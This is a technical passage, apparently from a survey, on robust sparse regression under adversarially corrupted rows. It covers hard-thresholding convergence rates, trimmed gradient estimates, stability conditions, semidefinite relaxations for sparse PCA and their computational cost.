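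This rate is wrong for κ above about 1.6. With r = 1/κ², their formula gives q = 1.281 × 0.75 = 0.961 at κ = 2, where the stated rate is 0.95, and q = 1.0512 × 0.95 = 0.9987 at κ = 10, where the stated rate is 0.99. For large κ, q is close to 1 − 1/(8κ²), so the number of rounds grows with κ², not κ.

The theorem still holds, because q stays below 1 for every κ. Let a = 1/(2κ). Then √ζ = a + √(1 + a²), and its reciprocal is √(1 + a²) − a, which is larger than 1 − a. So √ζ(1 − a) is less than 1. Liu and colleagues treat κ as a constant, and for a fixed κ the final error is still of order √ψ, but with a much larger constant, as the table shows.

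| κ | k' | q from the formula | Rounds to cut the starting error tenfold | Final error bound as a multiple of η√ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | κ²k = 4k | 0.961 | 57 | 32 |
| 2 | 4κ²k = 16k | 0.850 | 14 | 7.5 |
| 10 | κ²k = 100k | 0.9987 | 1,750 | 800 |
| 10 | 4κ²k = 400k | 0.974 | 88 | 40 |

Keeping 4κ²k coordinates makes q less than 1 − 1/(4κ), which is more than enough to restore the stated rate. Liu, Li and Caramanis made the same choice a year later in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2019). Their proof is different and gives a factor of 1 − 1/(8κ) under a stricter condition on the gradient error.

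The stronger gradient estimators need a number of rows that grows with the square of k' + k. At κ = 2, keeping 16k coordinates instead of 4k raises k' + k from 5k to 17k, and the number of rows almost twelvefold. A repair that needs fewer rows leaves k' at κ²k and requires a slightly better gradient estimate, with √α ≤ 2/(5κ) in place of 1/(2κ). The same algebra then gives q ≤ 1 − 1/(10κ), as originally stated. In practice, this lowers the tolerable ε somewhat.

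Whether k' must grow like κ² depends on the setting. In *Between hard and soft thresholding*, Liu and Barber (2018) studied the loop with exact gradients for general loss functions. They proved that keeping more than κ²k coordinates guarantees a loss at least as low as that of the best k-sparse vector. If the loop keeps fewer, there is a loss function with condition number κ and a starting point that the loop never leaves, even though some k-sparse vector has a lower loss.

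Liu and colleagues cite this result as proof that κ²k is necessary, which is too strong for their regression problem. In that problem β* minimises the population loss over all vectors, not just sparse ones, and the bound of Shen and Li uses this. With exact gradients the loop converges whenever √ζ(1 − 1/κ) is below 1. At κ = 2 this holds for k' = k, and at κ = 10 it requires about 23k coordinates rather than 100k. Any coordinates beyond that are a margin for errors in Ĝ.

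Other versions of step 5 need fewer coordinates even in the worst case. Liu and Barber show that the best possible thresholding rules need only a little more than (2κ − 1)k, or 19k at κ = 10. These rules also shrink the values they keep. One of them halves a value that is barely large enough to keep and hardly changes the largest ones. Axiotis and Sviridenko (2022), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding with Adaptive Regularization*, keep hard thresholding but add a penalty on the squared coefficients, with weights that the algorithm adjusts as it runs. This method also needs only on the order of κk coordinates. They also show that the κ² factor can't be improved for the plain loop on general losses. Both papers assume exact gradients, so combining their rules with a robust estimate would need a new proof. The gain may also be small on ordinary data, since Liu and Barber report that the different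 rules often perform almost identically except on problems built to be hard.

### One step or many

The first round of the loop is an estimator in its own right. At β = 0 the gradient samples are −yx, and when Σ = I their clean mean is −β*. An analyst can therefore skip the loop, estimate the mean of yx robustly and stop. Du, Balakrishnan and Singh (2017), in *Computationally Efficient Robust Estimation of Sparse Functionals*, proposed this under Huber contamination, with an ellipsoid method for the sparse mean. For noise of variance 1, they proved that about k² log d / ε² rows give a squared error of at most a constant times

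(‖β*‖² + 1) ε² log⁴(1/ε).

The sample size and the dependence on ε are nearly the same as for the loop, but the error grows with the length of β*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 0.05 × √11 ≈ 0.17 in the running example. If all ten coefficients were 10 instead of 1, it would be 1.6, with the same noise and share of forged rows.

The reason is the spread of the products yx. Along a unit vector v, the variance of yx over clean rows is ‖β*‖² + 1 + (vᵀβ*)², which in the running example is 11 in most directions and 21 along β*. A wider spread lets forged values shift the mean further without standing out. Most of the variance comes from the signal rather than the noise. A clean row can have a large y, and so a large product yx, simply because the coefficients are large, and the estimator cannot distinguish such a row from a forged one.

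The gradient samples at a general β have variance ‖β − β*‖² + σ² + (vᵀ(β − β*))² along v. As β approaches β*, this falls to σ² in every direction, so the adversary can shift the gradient estimate less without being detected. With coefficients of 10 and √α = 0.05, the loop's error bound falls from 31.6 to 2.6, 0.29, 0.10 and then 0.09 in four rounds, the same final value as with coefficients of 1. Larger coefficients only add rounds, and the number added grows with the logarithm of ‖β*‖.

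The difference is largest when there is no noise. If σ = 0, then ψ = 0 for both of the stronger gradient estimators, and the recursion reduces to new error ≤ q × old error. Even at q = 0.809, eleven rounds cut the error tenfold, and the iterates converge to β* although 5% of the rows are corrupted. The one-shot estimate would still be off by about ε‖β*‖, because the products yx vary from row to row even without noise.

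Exact recovery is possible without noise because each clean row satisfies y = xᵀβ* exactly. At β = β*, every clean gradient sample is zero, so a forged row that does not fit β* exactly stands out. An exhaustive search over sets of rows could also use this fact, but it would take exponential time. Liu and colleagues believe theirs is the first result to show exact recovery in polynomial time with a constant fraction of forged rows. The result is consistent with the lower bound for forged rows, which is proportional to σ and therefore zero when σ = 0.

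### Trimming each coordinate

The simplest way to make a gradient estimate robust is to treat each coordinate as a separate one-dimensional problem and discard its extreme values. Chen and colleagues used this idea in Robust Matching Pursuit in 2013, before it was applied in iterative gradient methods. Their algorithm makes a single pass. For each input j, it multiplies that input by the response in every row, discards as many of the largest products in absolute value as there may be forged rows, and adds up the rest. It then keeps the k inputs whose sums are largest in absolute value and uses those sums, suitably scaled, as coefficients.

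The algorithm discards as many of the largest products as there are forgeries. Either it discards every forged product, or the forged products that remain are no larger than the clean ones discarded in their place. In both cases the damage per input is at most about ε times the largest clean product. The algorithm needs only an upper bound on the number of forgeries, and overestimating k returns a larger set that still contains the true inputs. It also works when the forged entries are in different rows for different inputs, so possibly no row is entirely clean. In the simulation with 4,000 inputs, where the lasso and the Huber loss gave estimates near zero, trimmed products found more of the true inputs and had a smaller error, especially when many rows were forged.

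As a one-shot method, it has an error that grows with ‖β*‖. The 2019 paper by Liu and colleagues puts trimming inside the loop instead. For each coordinate, it sorts the gradient samples, removes a fraction of at least ε from each end and averages the rest. The cost is a sort per coordinate in each round. They prove that, with high probability, every coordinate of Ĝ is then within a constant times

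√(‖β − β*‖² + σ²) × (ε log(nd) + √(log d / n))

of the truth. The first factor is the spread of the gradient samples, and it shrinks as the loop proceeds. The logarithm comes from the size of the largest clean value anywhere in the table. A surviving forgery can't exceed that value, because otherwise all the values trimmed above it would be forged as well, and there would be more forgeries than the adversary may make.

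The loop does not need Ĝ to be accurate in all 10,000 coordinates together. Its progress depends on the error of Ĝ only through the inner product with a vector that has at most k' + k non-zero coordinates. That inner product is at most √(k' + k) times the largest coordinate error times the length of the vector. For a well-conditioned Σ, the final error is then of order

σ(ε√k log(nd) + √(k log d / n)).

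The second term is the usual sampling error, so k log d rows are enough, whereas the stronger estimators need k² log d. The covariance Σ can be arbitrary, with only a penalty that depends on κ. In a simulation with correlated inputs and outliers at ε = 0.1, the error fell at a steady rate, then levelled off at a value set by the noise. With σ = 0, it fell to machine precision.

The weakness is the factor √k in front of ε. It also appears in √α, the relative error of the gradient estimate. The loop contracts only if √α is small, so the proof requires ε to be at most of order 1/(√k log(nd)). For the running example with 2,000 rows, log(nd) is 16.8 and the limit is about 1.9%, ignoring constants. With k = 100, it is 0.6%. The logarithm is probably pessimistic, since the proof bounds the size of every trimmed value by that of the largest one. A direct calculation shows that the √k is not an artifact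 of the proof.

In the running example with unlimited data, suppose 5% is trimmed from each end. The adversary forges the true inputs and the responses as before but leaves the other inputs as ordinary normal draws. On every true input, the forged gradient samples are among the largest values, and trimming removes nearly all of them. But it also removes the lowest 5% of the values, which are all clean, so the average of the rest is too high and the gradient step is too small. The loop converges with each true coefficient at about 0.83 instead of 1.

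The same 100 rows out of every 2,000 cause the modest error of 0.17 in all ten coefficients at once, so the total error is √10 × 0.17 = 0.54, several times the 0.083 that no estimator can avoid. The attack gets worse with more true inputs, because the error in each coordinate widens the spread of the gradient samples in all the others. For k = 100, again with coefficients of 1, clean responses have a standard deviation of 10. If the adversary raises the forged responses from 6.3 to 20 to match, the first round estimates every true coefficient at about −0.4, which has the wrong sign.

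No rule that looks at one coordinate at a time can do much better. The adversary controls 5% of the values in each column and can shift the column's mean by a small amount that is undetectable from that column alone. The corruption is detectable when the columns are examined together. When the loop settles at 0.83, a forged row has a gradient sample of about 46 on each of the ten true inputs. Its projection onto the unit vector with equal weights on those inputs is about 145, while clean rows have a standard deviation of about 1.3 in that direction.

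## What the clean gradients must satisfy

Recognising a projection of 145 as forged requires knowing how widely clean gradient samples spread in every sparse direction at once. The proofs for the ellipsoid method and the filter therefore begin with conditions on the clean rows that guarantee the algorithm succeeds whatever the adversary does. They use probability only to show that a random clean sample satisfies these conditions with high probability.

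The proofs separate the two steps because the adversary forges rows after seeing the clean ones, and the algorithm then chooses weights or deletions that depend on both. The clean rows that remain are no longer independent draws, so the usual bounds for averages do not apply to them. A condition that holds for every large subset of the clean rows also holds for whichever subset remains. Separating the steps also lets one proof apply to many models. Du and colleagues prove a single theorem from five such conditions, then need only check the conditions for sparse means, sparse covariances, and linear and logistic-type regression.

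### The covariance of a clean gradient sample

Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables, so that Σ = I and G = β − β*. A clean gradient sample is then g = x(xᵀG − ξ), and its covariance is E[ggᵀ] − GGᵀ. The noise ξ has mean zero and is independent of x, so the cross terms vanish:

E[ggᵀ] = E[(xᵀG)² xxᵀ] + σ²I.

Stein's lemma, which is integration by parts against the normal density, gives the remaining expectation. For a smooth function f,

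E[f(x) xxᵀ] = E[f(x)] I + E[∇²f(x)],

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. Here f(x) = (xᵀG)², which has mean ‖G‖² and second-derivative matrix 2GGᵀ. Subtracting GGᵀ leaves

Cov(g) = ‖G‖² I + GGᵀ + σ² I.

Only the two terms of the spread that contain G vanish as β approaches β*. In the running example, when β is 0.1 away from β*, the standard deviation of a clean gradient sample is between 1.005 and 1.01, depending on the direction.

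The formula gives the covariance as a known function F of the mean. An algorithm with an estimate Ĝ can compute F(Ĝ), the covariance that clean samples would have if Ĝ were the true mean, and compare it with the observed covariance. Liu and colleagues show that an error e in Ĝ changes F by at most 4‖G‖‖e‖ + 2‖e‖², so the comparison becomes more precise near β*. The comparison requires knowing σ and knowing that Σ is the identity.

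### Stability

Let s = k' + k be the largest possible number of non-zero coordinates in G, which is 20 in the running example. The clean gradient samples are stable if the following holds for every set J of at most s coordinates and every subset that contains at least a 1 − 2ε share of the clean samples:

- the mean of the subset, restricted to J, is within δ(‖G‖ + σ) of G in Euclidean distance;
- the covariance of the subset around G, restricted to J, differs from F(G) by at most δ(‖G‖² + σ²) in every unit direction.

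Liu and colleagues show that δ is of order ε, up to logarithms. The share is 1 − 2ε because the adversary may delete a fraction ε of the clean samples and the algorithm may wrongly discard about as many more. The exact multiple of ε matters little. For example, *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, by Iakovidis and Pensia, uses 1 − 10ε, which allows for a filter that deletes up to three clean samples for each forged one.

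The condition on subsets also covers weighted samples in which no weight exceeds 1/((1 − 2ε)n). Any such weight vector is a weighted average of vectors that spread their weight evenly over a 1 − 2ε fraction of the samples. Deviations are convex functions of the weights, so they are largest at one of these evenly spread vectors.

The factor ‖G‖ + σ is, up to a constant, the standard deviation of the samples. With δ about ε, the squared error of the clean mean is therefore of order ε²‖G‖² + ε²σ². These terms are the α‖G‖² and ψ of the ellipsoid method.

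The restriction to s coordinates is necessary because the clean average is accurate on small sets of coordinates but not over all 10,000 together. Accuracy on small sets is also enough. Iakovidis and Pensia cite an inequality showing that if an estimate of a k-sparse vector has error at most t on every set of k coordinates, keeping only the estimate's k largest coordinates gives a total error of at most √6 t.

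### Why a random sample is stable

The proof is easiest to follow for standard normal vectors. It starts with a bound for one direction and then extends it to all sparse directions and all subsets.

For a fixed unit vector v, the average of vᵀx over n samples is normal with standard deviation 1/√n. Its absolute value exceeds t with probability at most 2e^(−nt²/2).

**All directions on one set of coordinates.** There are infinitely many unit vectors on 20 given coordinates, but each is within 1/4 of a vector in a net of at most 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, of them. If the error of the mean is at most t in every net direction, it is at most 4t/3 in every direction. Let M be the largest error over all directions. The direction where it occurs differs from the nearest net point by a vector of length at most 1/4, which contributes at most M/4 to the error, so M ≤ t + M/4. A similar argument for variances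 gives M ≤ 2t.

**All sets of coordinates.** There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 coordinates from 10,000, so there are about 5 × 10⁸⁰ directions to check. The probability that the check fails in any direction is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. This sum is small once nt²/2 exceeds the logarithm of the number of directions, which is 186. That is roughly s log d, or 184 here, so the error is of order √(s log d / n). Setting this error equal to ε gives n of order k log d / ε².

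**All subsets.** There are about e^(0.325n) ways to delete 10% of n samples. For a deletion set fixed in advance, the sum of vᵀx over that set, divided by n, has a standard deviation of √(0.1/n) and exceeds r with probability of about e^(−5nr²). Multiplied by the number of subsets, this probability still shrinks as n grows if r is above 0.255. This threshold does not depend on n. With high probability, the bound r then holds for all deletion sets at once, including the one the adversary chooses after seeing the data.

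Together these steps bound the error of the mean by a constant times

√(s log d / n) + ε√log(1/ε).

The second term does not shrink with n, and a better proof could not remove it. If the adversary and the algorithm together delete the top 10% of values along v, the deleted values contribute 0.176 to the average, not far below the 0.255 from the proof. Adding rows beyond k log d / ε² therefore improves stability very little. For the variance, the same steps apply to the squares (vᵀx)². These have heavier tails, so the second term becomes ε log(1/ε).

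### Heavier tails of gradient samples

Gradient samples are not normally distributed, even when the inputs and the noise are. Close to β*, the projection of a clean gradient sample onto v is −ξ(vᵀx), a product of two independent normal variables. The probability that such a product exceeds t falls roughly like e^(−t), while for a normal variable it falls like e^(−t²/2). A small fraction of the rows therefore accounts for much of the variance, and the adversary can delete those rows.

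The table shows what this allows in the running example with unlimited data. Variances are scaled so that the clean variance is 1. Forged rows that shift the average by t add about t²/ε to the variance. The last column gives the largest shift that leaves the total variance at 1.

| Clean values along v | Rows the adversary deletes | Variance these rows carried | Shift it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
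| normal | a random 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| normal | the most extreme 5% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| gradient samples near β* | the most extreme 5% | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Stability therefore has to limit how far deletions can lower the variance as well as how far they can raise it. Deleting 10% of the rows can raise an average of non-negative numbers by at most a factor of 1/0.9, but it can lower the average much more, and each reduction makes the forged rows harder to detect.

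Du and colleagues handle the heavy tails by truncation. For a fixed direction, they remove the squared projections above a multiple of log²(1/ε), which make up at most a 2ε fraction of the samples. The rest are bounded, so their average concentrates well, and the removed part changes the expectation by only about ε log²(1/ε). The worst subset for that direction is also easy to identify, because it omits either the largest or the smallest values. The resulting δ is of order ε log²(1/ε), or 0.45 at ε = 0.05, close to the 0.51 in the table. This δ produces the factor log⁴(1/ε) in their squared error.

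One step of this argument is incomplete because it treats the full-sample average of the squared products as a Lipschitz function (one with bounded slope) of normal variables, but the slope of this average is unbounded. A single squared product exceeds nε with probability about e^(−√(nε)), and one such value shifts the average by ε. For n = 36,800 this probability is about e^(−43), which is far too large to sum over e^186 directions.

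The conclusion still holds, up to logarithmic factors, because each sample has the same residual in every direction. A gradient sample is the vector x multiplied by the number xᵀG − ξ. If the proof first fixes this number for all n samples, the part of x perpendicular to G is still normal and independent of the fixed numbers. This leaves a weighted sum of squared normal variables, whose tail probabilities are small enough to sum over all the directions.

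### Where the k² comes from

If an algorithm could search all sparse directions, k log d / ε² rows would be enough, but that search is infeasible. Fast algorithms instead replace the matrix vvᵀ of a k-sparse unit direction v with any matrix X that satisfies three conditions. X has no negative eigenvalues, its diagonal entries sum to 1, and the absolute values of all its entries sum to at most k. For a covariance matrix S, the algorithm maximises the sum of S_ij X_ij over all entries instead of the variance vᵀSv. This search still includes every k-sparse direction, because the absolute entries of vvᵀ sum to (|v₁| + … + |v_d|)², which is at most k for a k-sparse unit vector.

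The candidates also include matrices that spread over thousands of coordinates, so counting sets of 20 coordinates no longer covers them. The standard proof uses Hölder's inequality instead: the error in the sum of S_ij X_ij is at most the largest error in any entry of S times the sum of the absolute entries of X. With a total of k to spend, an error of ε requires every entry of S to be accurate to ε/k, which is 0.005 in the running example. The matrix has about 50 million distinct entries, each an average over n rows, and the largest error among them is of order √(log d / n). Setting this equal to ε/k gives

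n of order k² log d / ε²,

which is the 368,000 rows of the ellipsoid algorithm. For an error of √ε, which is all the filter aims for, the same calculation gives k² log d / ε, or 18,400 rows.

The k² comes from the relaxation itself, not from the inequality, as a direct construction shows. Let X be the sample covariance of m of the clean, independent inputs, computed from n rows and divided by m. X has no negative eigenvalues, and its diagonal sums to about 1. Its off-diagonal entries are pure noise with an average absolute value of 0.8/(m√n), so the absolute values of all its entries sum to about 1 + 0.8m/√n, which reaches k when m is about 1.25(k − 1)√n. The measured variance for X is about 1 + m/n, although the true value is 1. The excess is then about 1.25(k − 1)/√n, which falls below ε only when n is of order k²/ε². With k = 10 and n = 36,800, X uses about 2,160 inputs and the excess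 is 0.059, already more than ε. Lower bounds suggest that other fast algorithms cannot avoid the k² either.

The mean of the clean gradients can be accurate to ε/k in every entry over the full clean sample, but not over every large subset. Near β*, an adversary that deletes the 5% of rows with the largest first gradient coordinate shifts the mean of that coordinate by 0.13, however many rows there are. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming Huber contamination, in which the adversary deletes nothing. Two of their five conditions concern single entries and need to hold only when all the clean samples have equal weight. Another two concern sparse directions and must hold for all permitted weights. The last limits the number of forged rows.

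Liu and colleagues extend the entrywise bounds to ε-corruption and apply them to the remaining clean rows, where the example shows that these bounds can fail. However, their filter needs only an upper bound on the variance the clean rows contribute. This variance is a sum of non-negative terms, so deleting rows cannot increase it, and an upper bound for the full clean sample still holds.

### The Hanson–Wright error and its repair

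An error of order ε is achievable under ε-corruption if every candidate X, like every sparse direction, keeps nearly its full variance after deletions. This means that no small set of clean rows can carry more than about ε log(1/ε) of the variance for any X. Balakrishnan, Du, Li and Singh proved this for normal data in 2017. Later papers extended it to subgaussian data, meaning data whose projections onto every direction have tails no heavier than those of a normal variable, up to a constant. In September 2026, Iakovidis and Pensia reported that the proofs in two of these papers, by Cheng and colleagues (2022) and by Sasai and Fujisawa (2024, not their paper on forged responses), used the Hanson–Wright inequality incorrectly, which invalidated the claims.

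The Hanson–Wright inequality bounds how far zᵀXz deviates from its mean for a fixed matrix X, but it assumes that the coordinates of z are independent. Subgaussian vectors need not have independent coordinates. For example, multiplying a standard normal vector by a single independent random number whose square is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability gives a vector z with covariance I and light tails in every direction. The matrix X = I/d is a permitted candidate, for which zᵀXz is the squared length of z divided by d. With d = 10,000 and independent standard normal coordinates, this value would have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.014. For this z, it is close to 0.5 or 1.5.

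The repair uses a recent theorem from probability theory. Van Handel (2025) proves in *On the subgaussian comparison theorem* that a constant multiple of a standard normal vector dominates any suitably scaled subgaussian vector in convex order, meaning that the average of any convex function is at least as large for the scaled normal vector. In *On Talagrand's Convexity Conjecture* (2026), Hua, Song and Tudose prove that any vector dominated in this way by a standard normal vector is the sum of three standard normal vectors, which may depend on one another, though two are not always enough.

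Every centred subgaussian vector z therefore satisfies cz = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ for some constant c and three standard normal vectors. Since the square of a sum of three terms is at most three times the sum of their squares, and X has no negative eigenvalues,

zᵀXz ≤ (3/c²)(g₁ᵀXg₁ + g₂ᵀXg₂ + g₃ᵀXg₃).

The known result for normal data bounds how much each term on the right can contribute over any small set of rows, so the same bound holds for the left side up to a constant. The three vectors may be dependent, because the proof treats them one at a time.

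Because of the constant 3/c², the inequality cannot show that the full variance is within ε of 1. The proof therefore uses it only for the deleted rows, whose contribution is already of order ε log(1/ε). For the full sample, the proof uses the entrywise argument, which does not require independent coordinates.

The result is the first polynomial-time method for subgaussian data with identity covariance that estimates a sparse mean to an error of order ε, up to logarithms, from a number of samples polynomial in k, log d and 1/ε. Iakovidis and Pensia prove stability only for ε up to 0.01, so their proof does not cover the running example. Their repair also does not carry over directly to regression, because gradient samples are products and have heavier tails than subgaussian vectors. The mistake they repair does not affect results that assume normal data.

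### Fresh rows for every step

These bounds all hold for a β chosen before seeing the rows. The one-shot estimator meets this condition because it uses β = 0. After the first gradient step, β depends on the table, so the gradient samples at β are no longer independent draws, and their average can be far from the population gradient. For example, at the ordinary least squares coefficients, the gradient samples average to exactly zero over the table, because least squares solves for the β that makes this average zero, while the population gradient, β − β*, is not zero.

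Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the table into T batches and using a new one in each round. This multiplies the number of rows needed by T, apart from a small change inside the logarithm. In the running example, three rounds are nearly enough if the gradient estimate is accurate, so the number needed rises from 368,000 to about 1.1 million. The analyst should assign rows to batches at random after receiving the table. An adversary who knew the batches in advance could put all the forged rows into one of the three and raise the forged share there from 5% to 15%.

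Under Huber contamination, the forged rows do not depend on the clean ones, so splitting makes β independent of the new clean rows. Under ε-corruption, this independence can fail. The adversary sees every clean row before forging any, so the forged rows in the first batch can depend on the clean rows in the second. Because those forged rows influence β, β can depend on the second batch's clean rows too.

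A complete proof for ε-corruption would need stability at all sparse β simultaneously. For sparse directions, this increases the number of rows needed by only a small constant factor, because a net over the possible errors β − β* only roughly doubles the logarithm of the number of cases. The entrywise accuracy that the relaxation requires takes more rows, about k³ log d / ε² with the simplest union bound, or 3.7 million in the running example.

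Liu and colleagues believe that splitting is an artefact of their analysis, and the least-squares example somewhat supports this. If the k relevant inputs are known in advance, the average gradient differs from the population gradient by about √(k/n), which is smaller than the sampling error that stability already allows.

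## Detecting corruption through the variance of sparse directions

Stability limits the variance of the clean gradient samples along any sparse direction, so variance well above that limit must come from forged rows. Forged rows also cannot move the average far along a direction without adding variance there. The ellipsoid method and the filter both rely on these facts and use most of their computing time to look for sparse directions with too much variance.

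### A shift in the mean raises the variance

Take a unit vector v and project every sample onto it, so that each sample becomes a single number. Suppose a fraction α of these numbers is forged. Let the clean ones have mean a and variance V₁, and the forged ones mean b and variance V₂. The overall mean is (1 − α)a + αb, so the forgeries shift it by t = α(b − a). The overall variance is the average variance within the two groups plus the variance between their means:

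V = (1 − α)V₁ + αV₂ + α(1 − α)(b − a)².

Since b − a = t/α, the last term equals (1 − α)t²/α. V₂ cannot be negative, so

t² ≤ α/(1 − α) × (V − (1 − α)V₁).

The squared shift is therefore at most about ε times the excess variance. For example, suppose the clean variance is 1 and the adversary moves 5% of the points by 4 units along v. The mean shifts by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and the variance rises by 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76.

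The more excess variance the analyst tolerates, the larger the shift that can go unnoticed. An excess of 1 allows a shift of √(0.05 × 1) = 0.22, and an excess of 0.05 allows √(0.05 × 0.05) = 0.05. These match the two error guarantees of Liu and colleagues, σ√ε for the filter and σε for the ellipsoid method. Near β*, where clean gradient samples have variance σ² in every direction, their filter stops at an excess of order σ², while their ellipsoid method continues until the excess is of order εσ².

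Both numbers are calculated for clean samples that keep a variance of 1. If the adversary also deletes the most extreme 5% of the gradient samples near β*, which carry about half of the variance, the allowed shifts rise to 0.28 and 0.17. At ε = 0.05, the stricter tolerance therefore helps less than the simple calculation suggests. A tolerance far below ε would not help either, because clean samples alone could then fail the check.

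Bounding the shift along every 20-sparse direction also bounds the error of the gradient estimate on every set of 20 coordinates. When v points along the error on such a set, the shift along v equals the Euclidean length of that error.

The careful adversary's rows, with inputs of ±2 and responses of ±6.3, fail this check by a wide margin. One direction that shows this at β = 0 has weights of equal size, positive on the ten true inputs and negative on the ten decoys. Along it, clean gradient samples have mean −2.2 and variance 16, while every forged sample has the value 56. With plenty of data, the forged rows shift the average by 2.9 and raise the variance to 178.

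The converse does not hold. If the adversary moves half of the forged points 4 units forward and the other half 4 units back, the variance rises by 0.8 and the check fails, even though the mean does not change. This takes extra computing time, but the rows responsible for the excess variance are still forged.

### Why the largest sparse variance is hard to find

The search would be easy without the restriction to sparse directions. The direction of largest variance would then be the leading eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix S, which power iteration finds by repeatedly multiplying a vector by S and rescaling. But when there are fewer rows than inputs, this eigenvector mostly reflects noise.

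The analyst instead needs the maximum of vᵀSv over unit vectors with at most 20 non-zero coordinates. This problem is called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). No known method can always avoid trying every set of 20 inputs. Even approximating the maximum to within a certain constant factor is NP-hard in the worst case.

The adversary can hide such a direction from a check of individual variances and covariances. Suppose the 4-unit move above is along a direction with equal weights on 20 inputs. Each of the 20 then moves by only 0.89 in the forged rows. Its variance rises from 1 to 1.038, and its covariance with each of the other 19 rises from 0 to 0.038. With 2,000 rows, the sample covariance of two unrelated inputs has a standard deviation of 0.022, so about 4.5 million of the 50 million pairs reach 0.038 in absolute value by chance. The 190 pairs that the adversary changed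 are hard to distinguish from these. The changes are conspicuous only when combined over the right 20 inputs, where they add 0.76 to the variance along the hidden direction.

### The semidefinite relaxation

The semidefinite relaxation is the matrix search that brings the k² into the sample size. It works because the variance along v is quadratic in v but linear in the matrix H = vvᵀ. H must be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, but it no longer has to come from a single sparse vector:

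λ* = max Σ S_ij H_ij, subject to H positive semidefinite, trace(H) = 1 and Σ|H_ij| ≤ k.

Alexandre d'Aspremont, Laurent El Ghaoui, Michael Jordan and Gert Lanckriet proposed this relaxation for sparse PCA in 2007, and Balakrishnan, Du, Li and Singh applied it to robust estimation ten years later. The average of two matrices that satisfy the conditions also satisfies them, so the permitted set is convex. The objective is linear, so every local maximum is also global, and general convex solvers can find one in polynomial time.

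The candidates include every k-sparse direction, so λ* is at least as large as the variance along any of them. A small λ* is therefore a certificate that the variance is small on all 4 × 10⁶¹ sets of inputs, which also bounds the error of the average.

The limit on the sum of absolute values excludes the noisy dense directions. For a direction v with equal weights on all 10,000 inputs, the absolute entries of vvᵀ sum to 10,000, well above the limit of 20 for 20-sparse directions.

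If λ* is too large, the solution H* is evidence of corruption. Like any matrix that meets the conditions, H* is a weighted average of matrices uuᵀ for unit vectors u, so λ* is the same weighted average of the variances along these vectors, and H* need not correspond to a single sparse direction. Each sample g gets the score (g − m)ᵀH*(g − m), where m is the centre of the samples. This score is the same weighted average of the squared projections of g − m onto the vectors u, and its mean over all samples is λ*.

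The scores show where the excess comes from. In the 4-unit example with unlimited data, λ* is 1.76 and H* is the matrix of the hidden direction. The forged rows are 5% of the table but account for 44% of the total score, averaging 15.4 against 1.04 for the clean rows. The filter uses the scores to choose which rows to delete. The ellipsoid method holds H* fixed and uses it to define a hyperplane that separates the current weights from the good ones.

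Liu and colleagues apply the relaxation to gradient samples, with the limit on the absolute entries set to k' + k, or 20 in the running example. They also centre the samples on a sparse average that keeps only the 40 largest coordinates, because the full average contains noise in all 10,000.

The filter uses the sample covariance itself in its maximisation. The ellipsoid method first subtracts the predicted clean covariance F(Ĝ), which makes its check precise enough to detect excess variance of order ε. The difference can have negative eigenvalues, and λ* then bounds how far the variance exceeds the prediction but not how far it falls short. A lemma in the original analysis does not account for this.

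### What the relaxation costs

The relaxation has about d² unknowns and as many constraints. Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model*, report that the best general solvers take time d^4.5 or more. The fastest complete method they know for sparse PCA needs on the order of d⁴/√n operations. The table applies these rates to the running example with 18,400 rows, the number the filter's guarantee requires, on a machine that performs 10¹² operations per second. It ignores constants and memory traffic. The filter of Liu and colleagues solves the relaxation again after each deletion, so a single gradient step can require about εn = 920 solves.

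| Computation | Operations | Time for one call | Time for 920 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| relaxation, general solver | 10¹⁸ | 12 days | 29 years |
| relaxation, fastest complete method | 7 × 10¹³ | 74 seconds | 19 hours |
| computing the covariance matrix S | 1.8 × 10¹² | 2 seconds | 28 minutes |

The ellipsoid method needs on the order of d² calls, or 10⁸ here. Even at one minute each, they would take about 190 years.

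The last row of the table shows why most work on faster certificates aims for a running time of about d². A check that fast takes little longer than computing S.

### Checking only the largest covariances

In their 2019 paper on filtering, Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced the relaxation with a certificate that requires only computing S and finding the largest entries of S − I. For a k-sparse unit vector v and clean covariance I, the excess variance along v is the sum of (S − I)_ij v_i v_j, which involves at most k² entries of S − I. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the Frobenius norm of those entries, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For any choice of k inputs, this norm is at most that of the k largest diagonal entries and the k² − k largest off-diagonal entries, in absolute value. If that bound is small, no k-sparse direction has a large excess,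 and the average is accurate on every set of k inputs.

In the 4-unit example, the 400 relevant entries are all 0.038, so their norm is 0.76, exactly the excess along the hidden direction. In other cases the check can greatly overestimate the excess, because the largest entries need not all belong to the same 20 inputs. If 190 separate pairs of inputs each have a covariance of 0.3, the norm is 5.8, although no direction has an excess above 0.3. This does little harm when the clean data has covariance I, because clean data should not have such entries.

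Sampling noise is the greater problem. With 2,000 rows of clean normal data, the 400 largest entries have a norm of about 2.2 by chance. Diakonikolas and colleagues accept a norm of order ε log(1/ε), which is 0.15 here if the constant is 1. The noise falls to that level at about 400,000 rows.

The certificate is valid for any distribution because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds for any data, but the witness depends on the data being normal. When the check fails, the algorithm may have to score each sample by a quadratic form zᵀBz, where z is the centred sample and B contains the large entries, scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1. Pensia (2024) points out in *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation* that this score always has variance 2 for normal data with covariance I. A forged row with a score of 50 therefore stands out.

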